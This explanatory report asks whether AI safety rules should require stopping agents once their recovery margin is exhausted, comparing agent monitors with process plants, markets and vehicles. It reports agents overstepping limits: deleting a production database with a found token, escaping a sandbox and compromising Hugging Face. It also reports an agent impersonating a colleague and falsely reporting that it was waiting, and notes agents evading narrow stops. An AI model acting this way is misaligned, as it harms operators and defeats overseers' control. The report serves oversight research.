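# Whether AI Safety Frameworks Should Require Stopping When Recovery Margins Are Exhausted

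## What is a recovery margin, and what does it mean to stop an AI system?

An AI agent is a system that uses tools, such as file systems, web browsers and payment services, to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human involvement. Suppose a company has an agent tidy its shared files, and the storage service keeps each deleted file for 30 minutes before erasing it permanently. At 2 p.m. the agent deletes a contract that the company still needs. If restoring the file takes 15 minutes, someone must start by 2.15, so a person who notices the mistake at 2.20 is too late even though the file exists until 2.30.

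The recovery margin is the time, distance, resources or attempts left for a corrective action to return a system to safety. The margin is exhausted when nobody can rely on any available corrective action to prevent irreversible harm. For the contract, that point comes at 2.15. These are working definitions, not settled terms of AI policy. AI companies and legislatures now face the question of whether laws and safety frameworks (written rules on what to do as an AI system's risks grow) should require someone to stop a system once its recovery margin is exhausted.

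In April 2026, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, in nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's incident entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The hosting company, Railway, gives its account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers who deleted a data volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. The same command sent through its programming interface took effect at once, and the agent used that route, with an access token it had found on the user's machine. Railway has since given both routes the 48-hour window, so a recovery margin is partly a design choice. Railway also recovered all the customer's data, although the OECD entry lists significant data loss.

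### What counts as recovery

Damage may be impossible to repair even while the undo window is open. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The party who wants it back must already have the authority to restore it without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. PocketOS seems not to have met the second condition, since it was Railway that recovered the database. The third can fail before the window closes. If a billing program reads the shared folder at 2.10 and sends out invoices based on the wrong terms, restoring the contract at 2.25 does not correct those invoices.

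Restoring can also do damage. In 48 small file-recovery tests, Waghmare and Sufi found that restoring a complete saved copy erased whatever other people had written since. Merging the two versions kept later work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits for someone else to resolve. So the recovery margin for a busy shared document can shrink much faster than its undo window.

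When the original state cannot be restored exactly, it may still be possible to compensate for the change, for instance with a refund or a corrected invoice. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) divides effects into reversible, compensable, pausable and irreversible ones, and argues that an undo should be judged by its consequences, not by whether the command ran. For example, reverting a local file does not recall a version that has already been published.

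It is hard to say how many of agents' actions are irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can call, putting 115 of them, about a fifth, in the least recoverable class and 333 in the read-only class. These labels are drafts. When one of the two authors reviewed a sample with AI help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft labels, and most of the others were rated harder to undo. The figures are better evidence that people disagree about what can be undone than of the actual share of irreversible actions.

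### Operators, safe states and restarts

The operator is the person or organisation running an AI system, who may not be its developer. In the April case, PocketOS was the operator and Anthropic had developed the model. Cursor, another company's product, connected the model to its tools, and Railway held the data. Railway, rather than the operator or the developer, controlled the undo window.

A system is in a safe state when people can leave it alone without it causing further harm. Switching off the file agent at 2.05 does not achieve this, because the storage service will still erase the contract at 2.30. Someone must also cancel the erasure and finish or reverse any incomplete file moves. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that brings them to a halt "in a safe state". But *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of forty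 AI governance instruments, points out that the Act does not define the phrase or explain how a system reaches that state.

A restart condition is what someone must show before a stopped system may run again. Going back to the last saved point can be a mistake. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, give the example of an agent editing a document. The agent saves version A, which passes a required check, and then version B, which fails it, before a tool call breaks. Restoring the newest save brings back the faulty version. Even version A is a sound place to resume only if its approval still holds and the next action is safe to take. Repeating a payment that may already have gone through, for instance, could charge someone twice.

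In 2026, OpenAI had to work out restart conditions for a whole model after it had already paused internal access. It paused access because the model, which was built for long unattended tasks, had gotten around the limits of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company built new tests from the failures, added a monitor that can pause a session, gave users more control, and replayed some of the earlier situations with the new safeguards in place before restoring limited access.

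### Four kinds of intervention

A stop is any deliberate interruption of an AI system's activity, whether partial or complete, temporary or lasting. People often use the word for measures that differ in what they leave running.

| Measure | What it does to the file agent | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Throttling | Cuts its speed, access or capacity, say to ten deletions an hour | The agent itself, and every 30-minute clock already started |
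| Pausing | Halts new steps but keeps the agent's place in the task | Commands already sent, scheduled jobs, the clocks |
| Rollback | Returns the files, or the agent's software, to an earlier version | The agent, unless someone also halts it, and any effects outside the saved copy |
| Shutdown | Ends the agent's operation completely | Commands already sent, the clocks, and the underlying model for its other users |

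Pausing a system or shutting it down stops it. Throttling slows a system without stopping it, and rollback is a repair that may or may not involve a stop. Zhang and Liu group rollback with retrying and replanning as ways to continue, and distinguish these from halting or handing the decision to someone else.

Throttling can be enough when speed is the problem. If a reviewer can check 100 deletions in the time available and the agent makes 300, most mistakes will become unrecoverable before anyone looks at them. Slowing the agent to 100 lets the reviewer check every deletion in time. When a system acts faster than its overseers can detect and intervene, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) recommends slowing it down or holding back its outputs until they catch up. If losses have already occurred, the paper calls for halting the system, auditing everything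 it did in the meantime, repairing the harm, and redesigning the system before it resumes.

Stops also differ in how much they shut down. A kill switch is a mechanism, built in advance, that lets an authorised party stop a system quickly. The one Axios describes in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, advise policymakers to look for the least disruptive intervention that will halt the incident, since cutting power to one chip has very different side effects from cutting power to a data centre. But a narrow stop may not halt the system. Perez notes that an agent cut off from one tool may retry or substitute another, and that a program whose server goes down can restart elsewhere.

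### Stopping a system and stopping development

The events that made stopping AI a political question in 2026 concerned both withdrawing systems already in use and slowing the development of AI. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone until it could restore access in stages. In July, days after OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken out and compromised the AI platform Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to pace AI development. In September, as Hall reports in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress, and within days its co-founder Jack Clark floated mandatory kill switches.

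Pacing AI progress delays the training or release of a more capable model. Unlike a kill switch, it doesn't stop an agent that is already deleting files. Perez makes the same point about the September proposals, which leave open who may stop a system already in operation and on what evidence.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded to the Hugging Face incident by pausing research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It examined each workload before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold.

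A recovery margin fits the first kind of stop more naturally, because an action is under way and the chance to correct it is limited. For a model that hasn't been trained yet, the nearest equivalent is the time left to build safeguards. The two kinds of stop overlap, though, because a model that uses tools during training or testing is already acting on real computers. The Hugging Face intrusion, for example, began in a test. "In operation" therefore has to include a developer's own experiments as well as products with customers.

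### Being able to stop and having to stop

A stop button is of little use if nobody presses it. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked emergency button beside them. The man died ten days later.

Rules about AI can likewise require the capacity to stop a system without requiring its use. Perez finds this gap in the EU AI Act, which requires a stop to be built but has no rule on activating it. The Act separately requires an operator to suspend use of a high-risk system when it has reason to think the system presents a risk, but does not specify the evidence needed or the conditions for restarting. In the United States, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill that has not become law, would require the capacity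 and let the government order its use after certain incidents.

The distinction matters because companies have reasons not to stop their systems. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that a local cutoff is probably technically trivial, but that using one puts a company at a competitive disadvantage and disrupts its operations. If Vermeer is right, requiring companies to build a cutoff will do little unless a rule also governs when to use it.

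### Four possible rules

Such a rule could take at least four forms. Suppose again that restoring a file takes 15 of the 30 minutes and that the company sets its limit at ten minutes to leave some slack.

- An automatic stop at a fixed limit. Software halts the agent as soon as any deletion has gone ten minutes without review, and no person has to decide. OpenAI has said it wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", Axios reports.
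- A duty on the operator to stop. The ten-minute mark obliges a person to halt the agent, and the operator answers for it if nobody does. OpenAI has an internal version for its most serious monitoring alerts: staff are to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.
- Graded restriction ending in a stop. The agent slows down at five minutes, loses its permission to delete at eight and halts at ten. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) sets out a mathematical scheme of this type, in which software can tighten an agent's limits but never loosen them. When the agent is at the edge of its safe region and the controls can tighten no further, the software stops it and people take over the recovery.
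- Case-by-case judgement. No limit binds anyone in advance, and whoever is responsible weighs the danger against the cost of stopping.

The first three need a limit that falls before the margin runs out. A stop at 2.15 protects files the agent has not yet touched, but it cannot save the contract. Even a stop at 2.10 saves the contract only if someone also starts restoring it. Case-by-case judgement does not require choosing a number, but it leaves the whole decision to people under time pressure. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley, pointed out to Hall that these people may have to decide before they have all the information.

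## How can a recovery margin be measured?

The most exact methods come from control theory, the study of how to steer systems that change over time. Control engineers distinguish between a system that is within its limits now and one that can also be kept within them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit the wall, but braking can no longer prevent the crash.

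### The viability kernel and the exit time

Suppose a car can slow down by 8 metres per second every second. The distance it needs to stop is its speed squared, divided by twice the braking rate. At 20 metres per second it needs 400 ÷ 16 = 25 metres. If the wall is 30 metres away, the driver has 5 metres to spare, which the car covers in a quarter of a second. If the driver has not started braking by then, a crash is certain, even though it is still more than a second away.

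The viability kernel is the set of states from which at least one course of action keeps the system within its limits forever. For the car, it contains every combination of speed and distance that leaves enough room to brake. The exit time is how long the system takes to break a limit. The car's exit time is 1.5 seconds, because that is when it reaches the wall if nobody brakes. The recovery margin is the time the car has left inside the kernel, which is only a quarter of a second. A driver who confused the two would think there was six times as long left to start braking.

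The kernel depends on what the controls can do as well as on where the system is. If worn brakes halve the braking rate, the car needs 50 metres to stop, so at 30 metres it is already outside the kernel. Staying within limits "for ever" can be easy, as it is for a parked car. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, but it can circle in a clear area while someone works out what to do next.

### Handing control to a backup

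Runtime assurance puts this idea into practice with software that monitors a system while it runs and overrides the human or automated controller when safety requires it. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the instructor, watching from another aircraft, called three times for the student to recover. During the third call, an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, and it recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

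One common design is the Simplex architecture. A main controller, which can be a person or an AI system that nobody has fully verified, steers for performance. A backup controller does something much simpler, such as braking hard. At each time step, a monitor predicts the state that the main controller's proposed action would lead to. If the backup could still bring the system to safety from that state, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup takes over immediately, while it still can.

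The monitor can look up the predicted state in a map of recoverable states that engineers prepared in advance, or it can simulate the backup manoeuvre on the spot. Maps are hard to compute for complex systems and tend to leave out some safe states. Simulations work better for complex systems, but they become less accurate the longer the manoeuvre lasts.

The switch to the backup must come before the system reaches its limit, while the car still has room to brake. It must even come slightly before the edge of the recoverable region, because the car keeps moving until the monitor makes its next check and the brakes respond. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second, the car can travel 2 metres between checks, and if the brakes take another 0.3 seconds to respond, it travels 6 more. The total of 8 metres is more than the 5 it had to spare. According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture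 for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), engineers commonly shrink the recoverable region by an amount based on the length of a time step and the fastest rate at which the system can change.

The F-16 system measures its margin in seconds. Its designers set "time available" to zero at the point where a recovery would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they felt they had to. The designers concluded from this that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds available. The system therefore has about a second and a half to act after an alert pilot would have done so and before it is too late.

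All this depends on an accurate model of the system. If the real brakes are weaker than the modelled ones, the guarantee no longer holds. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) likewise concludes that safe switching is limited by how engineers characterise the region from which the backup can recover.

The same design could work for a software agent that has a dependable backup. For the file agent, the backup would be a routine that cancels pending deletions and halts the agent. Before each action, a monitor would check whether that routine would still work afterwards. A deletion with a 30-minute undo window would pass this check, and a permanent deletion would fail. An email to a customer has no such backup, so the check has to come before the agent sends it.

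### The margin in seconds

For an agent that people supervise, there is a simpler calculation:

margin = time until irreversible harm − (detection time + decision time + stopping time)

A recovery margin is measured from the moment the fault occurs. Suppose an agent starts mistakenly overwriting a company's backups one by one and will reach the last good copy in 300 seconds. An alert appears after 40 seconds, the person on duty takes 120 seconds to decide, and the stop command takes 10 seconds to work. The margin is 300 − (40 + 120 + 10) = 130 seconds.

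If the agent works twice as fast, it reaches the last copy in 150 seconds, but detecting the fault, deciding and stopping still take 170 seconds, so the margin is minus 20 seconds. The operator can calculate this before any fault occurs, and so knows that nobody could stop a fault of this kind in time. The margin reaches zero when the agent works at about 1.76 times its original speed.

| Case | Time until harm | Detection | Decision | Stopping | Margin |
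|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 300 s | 40 s | 120 s | 10 s | 130 s |
| Twice as fast | 150 s | 40 s | 120 s | 10 s | −20 s |
| Twice as fast, quicker decision | 150 s | 40 s | 30 s | 10 s | 70 s |
| Twice as fast, automatic stop | 150 s | 40 s | 0 s | 10 s | 100 s |

Some deadlines do not depend on the agent's speed. The storage service keeps a deleted file for 30 minutes however quickly the agent deletes files. Similarly, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Physical AI* that a robot's surroundings keep changing while it senses and computes, so how quickly it must respond depends on the physical process.

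The formula also assumes that stopping is enough to prevent the harm. Stopping does protect the backups the agent has not reached yet, but someone still had to restore the deleted contract. When a repair is needed, the time it takes, 15 minutes for the contract, also has to go inside the brackets.

Typical response times can make the margin look safer than it is. If the person on duty usually decides in 120 seconds but takes 260 one time in twenty, the margin in that slow case is minus 10 seconds. The calculation should use slow response times rather than average ones, because a margin is exhausted when nobody can rely on a correction.

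### Estimating an agent's remaining room

A car obeys known equations of motion. An agent driven by a language model does not, and the effects of its actions depend on other programs and people. Nobody can compute its viability kernel as an engineer can for the car. Germán Marín and Jatin Chaudhary instead try to estimate how close an agent is to its limits from its behaviour. Their system, RiskGate, is the one in which software may tighten an agent's limits but never loosen them. As they set out in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, RiskGate allows an action only when

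capacity ≥ estimated unobserved risk + safety margin

Capacity here means how well the agent's record supports the action. Unobserved risk is the risk that a check on a single action would miss. It has three parts: drift in the agent's behaviour, unequal treatment of different groups of people, and actions that are harmful only in combination.

RiskGate tracks how much room remains with a Viability Index between −1 and +1. The index is a weighted average of the distances to limits on drift (50%), unequal treatment (30%), and the stability of RiskGate's own learning software (20%). A separate check covers harmful combinations, which are not in the index. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker makes five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination, each just below a $5,000 approval threshold. The index stays at about 0.91, well inside its safe range, and only the separate check blocks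 the fifth transfer.

RiskGate also forecasts when the index will reach zero by fitting a straight line to its last 50 values, but the forecast can be misleading. In another example, an agent that pre-approves loans gradually comes to block a larger share of applications from a minority group than from other people, and this gap must not exceed 25 percentage points. After 300 applications, the gap is 15.6 points and the index is 0.76. The forecast is that the index will reach zero after about 1,219 more applications, but the gap exceeds its limit after about 181 more. The forecast is too late because the index is an average, and good scores on the other two limits keep it high.

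This forecast overstates the remaining room almost sevenfold, so using it to decide when to stop an agent would be incautious, although Marín and Chaudhary call it "conservative". RiskGate also tracks each limit separately, which gives the right figure in this case. A recovery margin should therefore be based on the closest limit, not an average. Even a correct forecast of the exit time would not be enough because, as with the car, the last chance to act can come well before the limit is broken.

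RiskGate tightens its controls when the index falls below 0.3, when the forecast becomes too short, or when the agent breaks any limit. It stops the agent only as a last resort. The paper proves that RiskGate always has a permitted move, but only because stopping is always permitted and a stopped system counts as viable. The paper describes this result as deliberately weak. The result does not show that a stop leaves the agent's files or payments in a safe state.

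Never loosening the controls automatically guards against an attacker who might trick the software into relaxing them. *SafeHarness* (2026) instead describes software that restricts an agent's tools after detecting an attack, then restores them one level at a time after a run of safe steps, such as five. This prevents a single attack from disabling the agent permanently. But five safe steps don't bring back a deleted backup, so they are weak evidence that a lost recovery margin has returned.

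RiskGate has no empirical evaluation. Marín and Chaudhary report no detection rates, false-alarm rates or comparisons with other tools, and their worked examples use assumed numbers. The scoring system that adjusts RiskGate's drift thresholds also seems to contradict their stated preference for false alarms over missed dangers, because it penalises a false alarm twice as heavily as a missed anomaly.

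### Counting recovery attempts

A margin can also be a number of attempts. In one of Zhang and Liu's test programs, an agent gets at most three recovery attempts. The program also caps the steps it runs and outputs it creates at four times the task's planned length or step limit, whichever is larger. It records what the agent has done in a ledger that a rollback cannot change. If the ledger were part of the restored state, each rollback would erase the record of earlier attempts, and an agent could keep attempting recovery without ever reaching the limit.

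Saving progress lets an agent use less of a limited budget to recover from a failure. When an eight-step task failed at the last step, an agent that restarted from the beginning needed 16 actions in total, while one that resumed from its latest checkpoint needed nine.

Another of their programs decides whether an agent may continue at all. All 18 sessions designed to test its recovery limits terminated. The program also withheld permission in all 24 further runs where the rules forbade the agent to continue. Half of those runs involved an outside effect whose outcome was unknown, as when a payment may or may not have gone through. The safe number of retries is then zero until someone finds out what happened.

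Zhang and Liu wrote the rules and test cases themselves. Their results show that software can enforce a limit on attempts, but not that three is the right number. Reading a web page may warrant more than three tries, while sending a payment may warrant only one.

### Predicting violations from past runs

Another approach is to learn from past runs how often an agent in a given state goes on to break a safety rule. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) collected 357 runs of an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, covering 40 tasks in a simulated environment. After each step, they recorded the most sensitive data the agent had accessed, the most powerful type of tool it had used, and how reversible its actions were. Twelve rules converted these records into five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. For example, an agent that has read a password is at the elevated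 level. If it then makes an irreversible network request, it moves to the violated level, which the paper's model treats as permanent.

They then counted how often agents moved from one level to another and used the counts to calculate the chance of a violation within the next five steps. They set the threshold for a "point of no return" at 85%. In research and communication tasks, the chance was 85.1% from the mild level and 96.9% from the elevated level. In system administration and debugging tasks, it was below 5% from every level.

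This is a less strict condition than being outside the viability kernel. A car outside the kernel will crash whatever the driver does, whereas an agent at one of these points of no return will probably commit a violation if nobody intervenes, but there may still be time to stop it.

Dhodapkar and Pishori built a monitor from these probabilities and tested it on 72 runs they had set aside. It caught 94.7% of violations (36 of 38), with an average warning of 3.7 steps, and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe runs (4 of 34). A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of safe runs.

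The comparison makes the monitor look better than it is, because the type of task almost determined the outcome. All 100 research and communication runs ended in violations, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only 6 of the 157 technical runs did. A rule that flagged only the research and communication runs and the data-handling runs would catch 96.8% of violations and wrongly flag 11.7% of safe runs, without observing the agent. The monitor's detection rate is therefore poor evidence that it can tell a dangerous run from a safe one of the same type.

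The labels are also coarse. They record that an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not what the email contained. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that the agent may have properly removed the sensitive material from some of the messages counted as violations.

Whether a warning of 3.7 steps comes early enough depends on how long each step takes. At ten seconds a step, it gives 37 seconds. In the backup example, the person needed 120 seconds to decide and the stop took another 10 to work, so the warning would come too late for them, though early enough for an automatic stop.

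### What nobody can measure yet

None of these studies of software agents measured how long harm stays reversible. RiskGate counts operations until the agent breaks a limit, SafetyDrift counts steps until a violation, and Zhang and Liu count attempts. The time harm stays reversible, which is the first term in the time formula, often depends on outside people or programs, such as the billing program that might read the wrong contract at any moment. An operator who knows exactly how long a stop takes may therefore still be unable to calculate the margin reliably.

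The margin is also hard to measure when a system is already outside its safe limits. *SiLR* (2026) points out that software controls on agents generally assume the system starts within those limits. Infrastructure may start outside them and need several corrective actions to return. A negative index score shows that the system has broken a limit, but not whether it can still recover.

Faults that no monitor notices are the hardest to account for. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Errors typically entered about 18% of the way through a run, and the typical gap between an error and its first visible symptom was 67% of the run's length. In an hour-long run, that gap would be about 40 minutes.

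In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error was available before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Something flagged a deviation in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the fault. Detecting a problem therefore doesn't keep the recovery margin from shrinking unless someone acts on the alert. Restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have repeated.

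These percentages are rough because a language model annotated the runs and labeled its confidence as high for only 38 of the 95. Most of the runs involved answering test questions, where failure meant a wrong answer rather than irreversible harm. The percentages measure how long errors can stay hidden but don't measure how much damage they do in the meantime.

Wang and colleagues also describe a run in a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the next 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with the account still renamed. Nothing had flagged a problem, so a measure that starts at the first alert would have shown a full recovery margin throughout.

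## What do other industries do when safe limits are reached?

Chemical plants, factories, stock exchanges, vehicle makers and online services all have to act before a margin runs out. Their engineers and regulators make most of the choices before anything goes wrong, including what ends normal operation, what happens next, which condition counts as safe and when work may resume.

| Practice | Trigger | Action | Safe state | Restart condition |
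|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process plant | A temperature, pressure or level crosses a set point | Automatic equipment shuts the process down in a fixed order | Defined separately for each hazard | A person resets the system and follows the start-up procedure |
| Machinery | A person presses the emergency stop | The machine loses power, at once or after braking | Moving parts at rest | Someone releases the button, then gives a separate start command |
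| Financial markets | An index falls by a set percentage, or a broker exceeds its own limit | Exchanges pause trading, or the broker's orders stop | No new trades, though existing holdings remain | A fixed time passes and an auction sets prices, or the broker repairs the fault |
| Automated vehicles and robots | A fault or unsuitable conditions, with nobody taking over | The machine moves to the least risky position it can reach | A stable stop | Someone clears the fault or takes control |
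| Online services | Failures use up the period's allowance | The team stops releasing new versions | The current version keeps running | Reliability returns to its target |

### Process plants

Operators cannot simply switch off a chemical reactor. Suppose a reaction gives off heat and a pump circulates cooling water to remove the heat. If someone cuts the power to the whole unit, the pump stops but the chemicals go on reacting. They get hotter, the heat speeds up the reaction, and the pressure can rise until the vessel bursts, causing the release that the operators wanted to prevent. It would be safer to close the feed valve first, keep the cooling on until the reaction dies down, and only then switch off the pump.

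A safety instrumented system carries out a shutdown like this automatically. It consists of sensors, a logic unit that compares their readings with fixed limits, and equipment such as valves. Suppose the reactor normally runs at 150°C and nobody can control it above 190°C. Engineers might set an alarm at 160°C, so that a person can correct the problem, and an automatic shutdown, called a trip, at 170°C. The remaining 20 degrees allow time for the valves and cooling to work.

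IEC 61511, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, sets the rules for these systems. Its first edition, IEC (2003), required designers to specify the safe state and trip points for each protective function, and how quickly the system must bring the process to safety. Some safety functions work continuously and have no backup. If one of these develops a dangerous fault, the time to detect the fault and respond must be shorter than the time until the hazardous event. This is the same comparison as in the formula for an agent's margin in seconds. The second edition, IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), added requirements on security risks and on managing changes to the system.

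According to the 2003 edition, some safe states last only while the process is being controlled, so reaching a safe state does not always mean switching everything off. Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, distinguishes passive protection, such as removing power, from active protection, such as emergency cooling or injecting a chemical that slows the reaction. Active protection can fail if its own power or water supply fails, so those supplies count as part of the safety system.

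Designers must also look for states that are safe one at a time but dangerous together. If several vessels release gas at once to the same flare, which burns it off, they can overload the flare. A company that halts a hundred AI agents at once could have a similar problem if they all hand their unfinished work to the same few people.

After a trip, the plant normally stays in its safe state until someone resets the system. HSE advises against trips that reset themselves unless the designers can justify them. With a self-resetting trip, the reactor could start again as soon as it cooled below 170°C, with the original fault still there. SafeHarness, the software that gives an agent its tools back after a few safe steps, works more like a self-resetting trip.

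### Machinery

Under the standard ISO 13850, a single human action must be enough to start an emergency stop, and the stop overrides the machine's other functions. A related standard, IEC 60204-1, sorts stops by what happens to the power:

- Category 0 removes power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to rest under control and then removes power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to rest under control and leaves the power on.

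Some machines stop faster if the power stays on while they brake. A heavy roller might coast for 30 seconds without power but stop in three if its motor brakes it, so a category 1 stop, which cuts power after the machine has stopped, would free a trapped hand sooner. Category 0, which cuts power immediately, is the better choice if the electronics that control the braking may have failed. Category 2, which leaves the power on, suits a robot arm that needs power to hold up a load, but ISO 13850 does not allow it as an emergency stop because a machine with power could move again.

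Some stops injure people because they are too sudden. Perez describes how escalators in Washington's transit system slow gradually in an ordinary stop, halting within 60 inches so that riders keep their balance. An emergency stop is immediate and can knock riders over. That risk is justified when someone's clothing is caught, but not for routine maintenance.

Releasing an emergency stop button must not restart the machine. It only allows someone to give a separate start command, so if a colleague resets the button while someone is reaching in to clear a jam, the machine stays stopped.

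### Financial markets

Stock exchanges in the United States pause all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day, and near the close only this last limit applies. Trading resumes with an auction, in which the exchange collects orders and then sets a single price. The pause gives people time to find out what is happening, but it does not reverse trades already made.

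Exchange halts respond to moves in the whole market, but a single broker can lose large sums before the index moves. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) therefore adopted a rule in 2010 that requires brokers to block orders that would exceed preset financial limits. Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, broke that rule in 2012 and lost more than $460 million.

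The SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the loss to a routine update. In late July, a technician copied new code to seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market, but missed the eighth, which still held an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003. In 2005, it moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not retest the function afterward. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

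On 1 August, the eighth server therefore kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed that limit in under a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent the orders. Its monitoring tool relied on people to watch a screen, did not show them the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Another Knight trading group had some strategies that shut down automatically when their losses reached a limit, so the firm knew how to build such a control.

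Knight also had no procedure for halting the order system. Its staff looked for the fault while the system kept trading, and they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This made the problem worse by activating Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC concluded that the staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

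Of the five practices, this one is closest to the case of an AI agent that makes mistakes faster than people can decide what to do. It is a good argument for disconnecting first and diagnosing afterwards. At the same steady rate, an automatic $100 million limit would have stopped the orders after about 41 seconds, but Knight would still have had to unwind $100 million of unwanted positions at whatever prices the market offered.

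### Automated vehicles and walking robots

An automated vehicle's safe state is called the minimal risk condition. SAE International, an engineering body, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The trigger might be a broken sensor or rain heavier than the designers allowed for. Some cars first ask a human driver to take over, but a driverless car has to reach the condition by itself.

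The best place to stop a vehicle depends on which of its systems still work. Stopping in a motorway lane is quick but risks a crash from behind. Pulling onto the shoulder is usually safer, but it takes longer and needs working steering and sensors.

Pulling over, the usual manoeuvre, can be the wrong one. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, because it had not detected that she was underneath. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless taxis later that month, so the whole fleet needed the regulator's approval before carrying passengers without drivers again.

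A walking robot may be unable to stop safely where it is. During part of each step, it is falling towards a foot it has not yet put down. A common approximation treats the robot as a weight on top of a stick. To come to rest, it needs a foot at least this far ahead of its centre of mass:

distance = speed × √(height of the centre of mass ÷ gravitational acceleration)

A walking robot moving at 1 metre per second, with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the ground, has to place its foot about 30 centimetres ahead of its centre of mass to come to rest. If the motors lock when the front foot is only 10 centimetres ahead, the robot topples over that foot. If the motors lose power, the legs may fold. The robot therefore has to take another step, stand still and perhaps crouch before anyone cuts the power.

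*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, gives the same warning about robots that are balancing, carrying a load or in physical contact with something. It concludes that no single response is safe for every robot, and that the right one may be to reduce risk in a way that suits the task.

### Online services

Companies that run online services often set a reliability target and call the amount of failure it allows an error budget. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so a target of 99.9% allows 43.2 minutes of failure. A 30-minute outage leaves 13.2 minutes. A fault that breaks half of all requests uses the budget half as fast, so a full budget lasts 86.4 minutes.

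When the error budget runs out, the team stops releasing new features and works on reliability. It keeps the service running, because switching it off would only add to the failures. Google, which popularised the practice, has published a sample policy that freezes releases until the service is back within its target for the previous four weeks. The policy exempts urgent repairs and security fixes. The budget refills as old failures drop out of the four-week period.

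This rule is closer to pacing development than to a kill switch. A company could use a similar rule to decide when to give an agent new permissions, for example by withholding them after too many failed tasks. It would be a poor rule for irreversible harm. Someone who cannot load a page today can try again tomorrow, but waiting four weeks would not restore a deleted backup.

### What these practices have in common

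Most industries fix their limits in advance. The emergency stop button is the main exception, because it leaves the decision to whoever sees the danger. With a fixed limit, people don't have to argue about the threshold while the margin shrinks, but someone has to know the system well enough to choose it. Chemists can measure the temperature at which a reaction runs out of control, but nobody has an equally reliable figure for most AI agents.

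Designers also have to consider the downsides of stopping too often. IEC 61511's first edition requires them to state the highest acceptable rate of false trips. An AI safety framework could require the same of developers, so that they cannot comply by building a stop so sensitive that customers disable it.

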